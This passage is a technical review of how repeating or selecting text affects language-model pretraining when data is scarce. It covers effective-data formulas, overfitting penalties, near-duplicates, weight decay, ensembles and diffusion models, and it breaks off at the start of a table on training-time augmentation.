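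Hutter's memorising learner would gain nothing from a second pass over the same data, because it remembers everything from the first. Real models learn gradually, so in later passes they can learn more of what they only partly learned in the first.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) works out how long this lasts in linear regression, where the model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. Developers train language models in much the same way. The paper compares K passes over n examples with a single pass over a larger, fresh dataset. The effective reuse rate is how many times larger than n the fresh dataset must be to reach the same error.

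They proved that when K is much smaller than log n, the reuse rate is approximately K, so each pass helps about as much as the same amount of new data. When K is much larger than log n, the rate levels off at a value proportional to log n. The remaining error is then about σ²d/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes and d is the number of weights. This error comes from chance variation in the particular sample, and only new examples can reduce it.

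Yan and colleagues also analysed data with Zipf-like frequencies and no noise. For such data, the ceiling rises as a power of n, faster than log n. A larger dataset contains rarer items, whose weaker signals take more passes to learn.

In both cases, a larger dataset can be usefully repeated more times. An influential 2023 formula instead sets the same maximum value of repetition for datasets of any size. If Yan and colleagues are right, the fixed allowance for repeats in Epoch AI's estimate of the stock could be too low for very large datasets.

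But the proof depends on several assumptions. The main case is linear, and it requires the inputs to vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction and the number of passes to grow no faster than n^0.1. The most important assumption is a constant learning rate, which keeps the size of the adjustments the same throughout training. A single pass at a constant rate is somewhat wasteful, and the log n ceiling comes from repeated passes making up for this waste. Developers normally reduce the learning rate during training. Yan and colleagues calculate that under one such schedule the ceiling is at most a constant that depends on the inputs, however large the dataset becomes. Their experiments with a 0.3-billion-parameter language model found that larger datasets tolerated more passes, but the main runs also used a constant rate.

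Linear regression with a well-chosen learning rate also doesn't account for the harm that repeating data can do. A language model can overfit, meaning it learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) mathematically analyzes models that see the same examples in every pass. Their loss on new text can fall and then rise again while their loss on the training text keeps falling.

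Many formulas for repeated data count each repeated token as some fraction of a fresh one. That fraction can't be negative, so these formulas can't describe a training run that ends up worse than a single pass, as some of Chai and Xiong's did. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead lets repeated tokens reduce the data term as much as fresh ones, and adds a separate penalty for overfitting that grows faster than the number of repeats. A developer without new text would then do best to stop when another pass would raise the penalty by more than it reduces the data term.

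### Choosing data to beat the power law

The long-tail account also suggests that developers can avoid the slow returns by training on a different distribution of text, in which rare skills appear more often. Suppose a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill that appears once in every 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. It would need 10 trillion tokens of that text. If a collection had one example in every million tokens, 100 million tokens could be enough.

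Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether selecting examples from a single pool could do something similar. They analysed a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary. When the training examples are chosen at random, its error is inversely proportional to their number, because most new examples are far from the boundary and add little information. Keeping only the hard examples close to the boundary can reduce the error faster.

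If the trainer always keeps the same share of the pool, the error eventually goes back to following a power law. But if the trainer keeps a smaller share each time the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. In tests with image classifiers, Sorscher and colleagues found that selection beat the power law over part of the range. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best methods could discard only about 20% of the images without hurting performance.

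The exponential curve includes only the examples that the trainer keeps. The raw pool has to grow much faster than the set of kept examples, so the method saves computing power when data is plentiful but helps little when data is running out. Sorscher and colleagues found that with a small pool, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random.

The trainer also needs an almost perfect way to rank examples. Sorscher and colleagues measured ranking error as the angle between the true boundary and the one used for ranking. At an angle of 10 degrees, a trainer with a very large pool gains nothing by keeping less than 24% of it, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued that methods that rank examples by a score generally do badly when they keep 30% or less of the data. Such methods cannot produce an exponential curve, because that requires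 keeping ever smaller shares.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to training data with wrong labels. They compared small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate sources of labels. Keeping all the data was best except when the dataset was large and the labels were accurate, in which case a small set of hard examples was better.

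Dohmatob and colleagues used this result to explain some puzzling findings about training language models to solve mathematics problems. In one comparison using AIME, an American mathematics contest, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7%, against 50.2% for the same base model trained on 114,000 examples. But on the hardest questions, training on a million examples gave a score of 64.9%, against 28.4% for 1,000. They suggest that the base model was already good at most of the questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine its skills, but it was weak on the hardest ones and needed far more examples. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the training sets differed in more than size.

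There is also a theoretical case for filtering very little. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, propose that a large model can process junk in parts that do not interfere with what it learns from good text. They proved for a simple linear model that poor data does no harm if the inputs from different tasks are completely distinguishable and the model has enough capacity for all the tasks. A smaller model has to compromise between tasks. False statements that look exactly like true ones would violate the first condition. The proof also explains only why junk might be harmless, not why large models trained for long enough did better in their experiments on unfiltered web text than on filtered text. That may be because a filter that removes most of the web also removes many rare facts.

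*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) likewise found that the best share of the data to keep rose roughly as the fourth root of training compute. This is compatible with the advice of Sorscher and colleagues to select more strictly as the pool grows, which applies when a developer's supply of text grows faster than its compute. If compute grows faster than text, as in the data-wall forecasts, the developer should filter less strictly.

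## Experiments that repeat the same text

A developer whose compute grows faster than its supply of text can filter less strictly or train on the same text again. Repeated passes are normal in most of machine learning, but until about 2023 developers of large language models usually made only one pass, and some researchers advised against reusing any text. Several groups have since trained hundreds of small models to measure how much further passes help. They agree that a second pass is nearly as good as new text, but disagree about how fast the benefit falls after that. This affects forecasts of a data shortage, because Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text assumes that repetition multiplies the value of good text by two to five.

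### The four-epoch rule

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. They used subsets of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and always repeated the whole subset, shuffling it after each pass. In the main comparison, they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion. With 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

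Test scores followed the same pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues tested models with 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, training five copies for each amount of repetition to allow for chance. Scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, then fell. Many researchers now treat four epochs as a rule of thumb for how many times a developer can safely train on the same text.

To predict such results, the team assumed that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, D′, which is the number of fresh tokens that would have been just as useful:

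D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. D′ replaces D in the scaling law. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to 182 runs and got an R* of 15.39, which makes each epoch worth about 6% less than the last. Four epochs are worth 3.7U, sixteen are worth 10.6U, and no number of epochs can be worth more than 16.4U. A developer with 10 trillion unique tokens could therefore get the value of 37 trillion from four epochs. Going from 16 epochs to 32 would add the value of only 38 trillion but require processing another 160 trillion.

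The R* value of 15.39 is much less certain than its two decimal places imply. Before fitting it, the team removed runs in which extra passes or parameters had made the model worse, because the formula allows repeats to become worthless but never harmful. The team also discounted surplus parameters, those beyond the best number for the unique text, in the same way as repeated data. When it discounted only the repeated data, R* was 2.9.

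*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, by researchers at Cornell University, re-examined the scaling law's other constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to DeepMind's runs on C4. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's own single-pass models, while constants fitted to those models explained 99%. Using the new constants, the Cornell researchers got an R* of 23.8 from the 2023 runs of up to 64 epochs. Their own experiments, on models with up to a billion parameters, gave 7.8.

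| Fit | R* | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, discounting only repeated data | 2.9 | 1.8U | 2.9U | 3.9U | 3.9U |
| Cornell runs | 7.8 | 1.9U | 3.5U | 7.6U | 8.8U |
| 2023 runs, as published | 15.4 | 2.0U | 3.7U | 10.6U | 16.4U |
| 2023 runs, better scaling law | 23.8 | 2.0U | 3.8U | 12.1U | 24.8U |

Under any of these fits, four epochs are worth roughly three to four times as much as one. The fits differ much more for heavy repetition. Reaching Epoch AI's top multiplier of five would take about six passes under the published fit and would be impossible under the lowest.

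### What a repeated token costs

The 2023 formula's value for repeats comes from a fitted curve. Chai and Xiong measured it more directly by comparing each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. Comparing it with a single pass over the same text shows whether the extra passes were worth the compute. Comparing it with a single pass over fresh text, with the same total number of tokens, shows what the developer lost by not having new text. A run can easily do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

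They report loss in bits per byte, which makes it easier to compare models that split text into tokens differently. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 on the scale used so far.

In one run, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. One pass over 50 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0296. Judging by other single-pass runs, the model did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, or 85% of the 25 billion it repeated. But loss falls so slowly with more data at this scale that an error of 0.002 bits per byte, about the smallest difference the experiments could detect, would move the estimate to anywhere between 63% and 112%.

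The main experiment was a grid of 175 runs covering five models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter (counting repeats), and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value fell in later epochs, and fastest in short runs. In runs of eight epochs, the average repeated token had zero or negative value at 5 tokens per parameter, but was worth 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

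Chai and Xiong found that the average repeat falls to half the value of a fresh token after about this many epochs:

R_c = 2.7(D/N)^0.24

The average repeat falls to half the value of new text after five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after ten or eleven at 300. The last pass is worth less than half, because half is the average over all the repeats. The formula published in 2023 puts this point much later, at about the 25th epoch.

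Long runs tolerate more repetition because the cost of repeating falls quickly as the unique text per parameter increases. The benefit of fresh text also falls, but more slowly. Chai and Xiong describe the cost with a single variable, z, which is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter:

z = (R − 1)N/U

Repeating text raised the loss by about 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte compared with training on fresh text at equal compute. A high z means the model has many parameters for each unique token and has seen each token many times, which makes overfitting more likely. The parameter count, N, includes the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a very small model.

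If a model trains for four epochs on a total of 20 tokens per parameter, the unique text is five tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 = 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. With the same total, eight epochs would give a z of 2.8 and an extra loss of 0.06, and sixteen would give a z of 12 and an extra loss of 0.29. Each doubling of the number of epochs roughly doubles the repeats and halves the unique text, so the extra loss rises roughly with the square of the number of epochs.

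The simplest penalty in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* also depends on z. It adds 0.023·z to the ordinary loss, or about 0.014 in the four-epoch example, while Chai and Xiong's penalty converts to about 0.03. The Cornell team used different web text and a different training method, so the agreement on z is good evidence that it is the right variable, though the size of the penalty depends on the setup.

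The effective-data formula cannot reproduce the worst of these runs. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs directly with a single pass over the same text. Of these, 21 ended up worse than the single pass, nearly all with a high z. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed another formula that allows for overfitting and refitted it to five published sets of language-model runs. In every set, it predicted larger runs better than the existing formulas did. Under this formula, as text becomes more expensive, it is better to buy less of it and make more passes.

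Repetition should do very little harm to many real models, because developers train them for far longer than 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled figures for 257 models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. If a model reached 210 tokens per parameter by making four passes over its data, z would be 0.06 and repetition would raise the loss by about 0.001 bits per byte, too little for Chai and Xiong to have detected.

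Those models had plenty of text for their size. If a developer keeps adding compute but no new text, the extra compute eventually stops helping. With half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong calculate that the loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more compute than this raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more passes over the text. The position of this small-scale data wall depends on the training recipe, and stronger safeguards against memorisation can move it.

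### Whether larger models tolerate fewer repeats

Some researchers found that repetition harms larger models more, while others found that models of very different sizes did well with about four epochs. Differences in what the experiments held constant as the models grew explain much of this apparent conflict.

In one set of runs, Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same billion tokens of web text. The table shows how bits per byte changed for the five largest models, compared with one pass over the same text.

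| Parameters | Epochs at lowest loss | Change after 4 epochs | Change after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.074 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.077 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.101 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | −0.091 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | −0.090 | +0.496 |

When models train repeatedly on the same text, larger models reach their best result sooner and then get worse faster. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. Larger models still benefited more from a second pass, which lowered the loss by 0.065 bits per byte at 2 billion parameters and by 0.031 at 14 million.

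The pattern changes when the text grows along with the model. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, and the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. In another test, they fixed the total at 20 tokens per parameter and drew half of it from a subset that the model trained on eight times. This repetition raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters but only 0.022 at 1.2 billion.

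The variable z accounts for these differences. If U stays fixed, z rises in proportion to N. If U rises in proportion to N, z falls only slightly, because the vocabulary takes up a smaller share of a larger model. A larger model therefore needs fewer repeats if it has the same text, and about the same number if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model.

This explains several earlier results. Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that repetition did more harm to larger models, but according to Chai and Xiong, that study gave every model the same amount of text. Muennighoff and colleagues used more text for larger models in their main comparison, so four epochs gave a z of about 0.6 and did little harm. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that the repeats filled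 about a tenth of the training run. A model with 800 million parameters then did no better than a model half its size. At 100 training tokens per parameter, the repeated subset would hold 0.1 unique tokens per parameter, and its z would be close to 1,000.

Researchers also disagree about how to spend extra compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of it into more passes, with a smaller model than the Chinchilla rule implies. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* recommends a larger model and fewer passes. The Cornell researchers tested both recommendations by training a model at the size and number of passes each formula gave. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the Cornell formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The Cornell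 model reached a loss of 2.88, against 2.96 for the other, and did better on average across 19 language tasks.

A larger model can be the remedy even though larger models tolerate fewer repeats, because fixing the text and compute also fixes the product of N and R. As the model grows, z = (RN − N)/U therefore falls slightly. In this test it was 8.8 for the larger model and 11.4 for the smaller. When the Cornell team refitted the 2023 formula with better constants, the formula's recommendation reversed. The original advice to use smaller models therefore seems to have come from a fitting error, although a smaller model is still cheaper to run.

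### A disagreement that remains

One study does not fit this account. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text:

R* = K(U/N)^−0.42 · N^−0.41

K is a constant. Both exponents are negative, so repeats lose value faster in larger models and in models with more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the formula gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to larger models, Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only at around 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger or longer-trained models should make fewer passes over the data.

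Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite. In their grid, the value of repeats rose with tokens per parameter and hardly depended on model size. Differences in z cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups compared models at matched ratios of text to parameters. Chai and Xiong suggest that the method matters, since Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeats from a fitted scaling law, and where the curve is flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in tokens. When Chai and Xiong inferred the value from a law fitted to their own data, they found no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, although their direct measurements showed a clear rise.

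The training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, while Chai and Xiong used none. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are the more reliable method, but most developers use weight decay, so Qin and colleagues' experiments are closer to normal practice in that respect. A fair test would combine Qin and colleagues' recipe with Chai and Xiong's single-pass comparisons. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear whether heavily trained models gain more or less than others from reusing text.

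### What the text is and how the repeats are arranged

Some kinds of text can be repeated more times than others before the loss starts to rise. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens of each. The loss on every source kept falling through at least four epochs. By the sixteenth, the loss on code from GitHub had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. In larger models with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, twelve passes over web text gave a lower loss than one pass, but twelve passes over code gave a loss 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher than one pass.

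The sources with a more predictable mix of tokens generally fared worse. Code reuses a small set of words and symbols, so each pass may contain less that the model has yet to learn, but seven sources are too few to establish the reason. Filtering web text more heavily seems to make little difference. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the penalty was only 5% smaller on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, than on the broader collection it came from.

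Code seems to tolerate fewer repeats than prose, which is a problem for developers because good code is scarcer than ordinary web text and they have more reason to repeat it. A single limit on repetition for a whole training set could allow too many passes over code and too few over books.

The spacing of repeats matters even more. Chai and Xiong split a dataset into blocks and compared a model trained on the whole set several times with one trained on each block several times before moving to the next. Both trained on the same tokens equally often, but repeating the blocks back to back raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Changing the order of the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. Concentrating the same number of repeats on less text also did some harm. The loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher when a model trained on a ninth of its distinct examples four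 times and the rest once than when it trained on a third of them twice and the rest once.

Real training sets often contain unplanned repetition, such as licences, boilerplate and popular passages that appear on thousands of pages. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, where a tenth of the training tokens came from a subset repeated up to 20,000 times. They fitted a scaling law to runs without repeats and used it to calculate how much compute such a run would have needed to reach the same loss as a model trained with repeats. They expressed the damage as the compute wasted.

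The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues had found the same peak and suggested that it depends on how much of the model's capacity goes to memorisation. A model can memorise a tiny subset with little of its capacity, however often the subset appears, and it cannot memorise a large subset that appears only a few times. In between, the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues also found that repetition disproportionately harmed the parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier in a passage, which models rely on to handle unfamiliar text.

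Repeated data also harms larger models. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the peak shifts with model size according to a power law, and that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute. A set of duplicates that did no visible harm to a small test model could therefore be close to the worst case for the full-sized one.

At lower counts, repeating part of the data does less harm than z implies. Chai and Xiong repeated subsets up to 32 times and found that their rule for whole datasets predicted about four times the harm they measured. Every combination they tried in that study was still worse than fresh text. A developer might accept that harm to include more of a valuable source, but these experiments could not show such a benefit because they measured loss on the same kind of text.

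### Near-duplicates

All these experiments treat a token as either fresh or repeated. The distinction is less clear on the web, where thousands of pages can report the same event or explain the same theorem in different words. Standard software removes exact copies and pages with nearly identical wording, but leaves paraphrases and translations.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, examined whether a model treats altered versions of a page as new. They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered each in several ways, including translating it into Chinese, French and German. For each version, they calculated how training on it would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the changes from a page and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated pages. The changes became more alike as the models became more capable, so a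 translation is closer to a repeat for a strong model than for a weak one.

They also counted near-duplicates in a collection of about 190 million pages from which exact copies had already been removed. They represented the meaning of each page as a list of numbers and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. Pages get closer together as any collection grows, and in samples of up to about a million pages they did so at a steady, predictable rate. In samples of more than 10 million, close neighbours were much more common than that rate implied. In a collection of machine-written pages, this change appeared at about a tenth of the size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

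A simple formula shows how the two trends could combine. Suppose a developer trains on n documents that express K equally common meanings, and let ρ be the share of the training signal that comes from a document's meaning and not its wording. The number of effectively independent documents is then

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 10 billion documents and a billion meanings, this gives 5 billion independent documents if ρ is 0.1 and 1.7 billion if ρ is 0.5. A better model has a higher ρ, so the same collection gives it fewer independent documents.

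The training experiment in the same study is less convincing. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from limited pools. The small models performed normally, but the larger ones fell increasingly behind models trained on nearly unlimited text. However, the larger models also trained on more tokens, as the Chinchilla rule requires, so they saw each document more often. Ordinary repetition could account for much of the result, and the harm from real near-duplicates remains unmeasured.

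Even so, the crowding matters to the argument over the data wall, because token counts include every uncollected web page as if it were entirely new. If many of those pages restate what a developer already has, they are worth less to a strong model than fresh text, but more than another epoch on the existing data.

### How far the results carry

These models are small by current standards. The largest in the 2023 experiments had 8.7 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong's largest had 2 billion, and the largest in their main grid had 361 million. They also tested only dense models, whereas many of the largest models now use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For such models, it is unclear whether z should count all the parameters or only those used for each token, and one count can be many times the other.

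The numbers also depend on the training settings. Weight decay limits the harm from repetition, and Chai and Xiong didn't use it, so their penalties are probably too high for models that do. The Cornell researchers and Bryant kept most settings the same for every model size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises this practice because the best settings change with scale, and a formula based on poorly tuned runs can recommend the wrong model.

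The value of repeats for a large model is therefore uncertain. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 30 trillion unique tokens and makes four passes. Under the published 2023 formula, this is equivalent to training on 112 trillion fresh tokens. The formula from Qin and colleagues gives at most 35 trillion, though this extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained. The difference in loss is small, however. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the extra passes would lower the loss by about 0.009 on the first estimate and 0.001 on the second. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 0.08 apart, although that was measured on a different text. If these estimates are roughly right, neither repeating web text nor adding an equal amount of new web text would produce another gain of that size.

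Nearly all the evidence is about loss, and its implications for capability are less certain. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same average benchmark results, whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. But the models were too weak to answer most mathematics and coding questions, so for those the researchers measured how much probability the models assigned to the correct answer. None of these experiments tested the long coding and research tasks that the best models now perform.

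## Experiments that get more from a fixed body of text

Chai and Xiong calculated that, with half a billion unique tokens, extra compute stops helping after about five passes over them. They used a single training recipe, so the limit might come from the recipe rather than the text. Other researchers kept the text fixed and changed the training method, and several of their methods reach a much lower loss than ordinary repetition.

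Such a gain may come from extracting more from the text or from importing knowledge from a second model trained on other text. Importing knowledge helps a developer that has access to a model trained on more good text, but it does little for a company that has already trained its own models on most of the good text available.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of filtered web text to find how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. For their baseline, they followed normal practice, tuning the number of epochs and the model size. Too many epochs or parameters made the models overfit. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the baseline's best loss was 3.75.

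Much stronger weight decay removed this limit on size. Because weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. Developers commonly use a setting of 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting rose from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and above. With these settings larger models were always better, and the loss followed this curve, where N is in billions of parameters:

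L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

By this formula, no single model trained this way would get below 3.43 on this text, however large it was.

An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat the 3.43 limit. Kim and colleagues trained the models on the same text with different random starting values and data orders, then averaged the scores the models gave each possible next token. One explanation, which they take from earlier theory, is that a passage often contains several clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones.

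Running eight models for every answer takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues distilled the ensemble into a single model. They had the ensemble generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
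|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| Single model of unlimited size, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from eight | 3.36 |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That figure depends on two extrapolations to infinite compute, one for the number of models and one for their size. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text, and a single model of that size matched it on 2.09 times as much. The gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens. No outside text or model was involved, so all of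 these gains come from extracting more from the same text.

So the limit under ordinary training came largely from the method. But getting past it takes a great deal of compute. The largest models in these experiments had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, 30 trillion tokens would require five models of 210 trillion parameters each. Training them for sixteen epochs would take about 3 × 10^30 operations, over 400 times the hypothetical run of 7 × 10^27 in *Musings on Text Data Wall*. Stronger weight decay would also help current models less, because they have far more training tokens than parameters and so overfit less.

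The gain in loss would also be smaller at that scale. Under the two sets of Chinchilla constants, going from 30 trillion to 150 trillion tokens of text would lower the loss by only 0.011 to 0.025. These constants may understate the benefit for very large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual scaling law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In the paper's experiments with 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, the increase was greater for larger models.

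These methods are more practical for specialised text, where a developer may have only a few billion tokens. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is too generous because the 73-billion-token model used the original training settings while the others used smaller batches. That change alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

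### Diffusion models

Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

Hiding tokens at random lets a model train on the same passage in many different ways. An ordinary model makes the same 20 predictions on every pass through a 20-token sentence. With masking, a model can predict each token from any subset of the other 19, which allows 20 × 2^19, or about 10 million, different predictions. Many of these are nearly alike, and masking adds no information because every word still comes from the original sentence, but it does make the sentence harder to memorize.

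In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They also fitted the 2023 formula for repeated data to both kinds of model. The formula's constant R*, which is higher when repeats lose value more slowly, was about 500 for diffusion and 31 for next-token training. They estimate that repeated text is almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs of diffusion training, compared with about four epochs of next-token training.

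Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that diffusion models eventually overfit. From more than 21,000 training runs, they estimated that the best number of epochs rises with the amount of unique text (U) and falls with model size (N), in proportion to U^0.39/N^0.55. They predicted that a model with 10 billion parameters could train for about 1,100 epochs on a trillion tokens before its loss rose.

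Diffusion training is a poor choice when fresh text is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier studies of single-pass training in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match next-token models. Ni and colleagues found that, with a fixed compute budget, the best diffusion model is smaller than the best next-token model and trains on two to five times as many tokens. Diffusion models need more compute mainly because they need more training steps. In a small comparison, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the same number of steps took only 4.7% longer with diffusion. Diffusion models may need more steps because they learn only from the hidden tokens in each passage and have to learn to predict in every order.

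Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated how much compute diffusion needs before it overtakes next-token training on U unique tokens:

C ≈ 190 × U^2.17

For 100 million tokens, the crossover is at about 5 × 10^19 operations, which is within a university's budget. For a trillion tokens, it is at about 2 × 10^28. The run that Ni and colleagues describe, with 10 billion parameters and 1,100 epochs, would take 7 × 10^25, so by this formula a next-token model would still be ahead. For 10 trillion tokens, the crossover is at about 3 × 10^30. These figures are extrapolated from tiny datasets and could be wrong by a large factor, but they suggest that diffusion will offer little help with the shortage of web text for years.

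### Whether the gain comes from diffusion

The baseline in that comparison used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for heavy repetition. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with both weak and strong weight decay, using 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters. At 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the next-token model. With strong weight decay, the next-token model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. The large gap had disappeared, although the two models' losses are not exactly comparable because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true value.

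*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hiding tokens separately from the rest of the diffusion method. The experiments trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. An ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8% on six tests, and a diffusion model averaged 48.1%. A next-token model that read passages with tokens hidden at random scored 48.0%, which is nearly all of the diffusion model's gain. Raising weight decay to 0.5 brought the score to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the values inside some of the model's layers during training, brought it to 51.3%.

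Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens from next-token models and saw no benefit. They attributed diffusion's advantage to the variety of orders in which it predicts tokens. To test this, they trained next-token models on passages with the tokens rearranged into up to 16 different orders, and with 16 orders the loss came close to that of diffusion. The disagreement over masking may be due to training length. Their test lasted 50 epochs, and Gao and colleagues found that heavy masking makes a model worse at first but better later.

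Both explanations treat diffusion as data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training examples that preserve what the model should learn from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of augmentation in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using a next-token model with 150 million parameters trained on only 75 million unique tokens.

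| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
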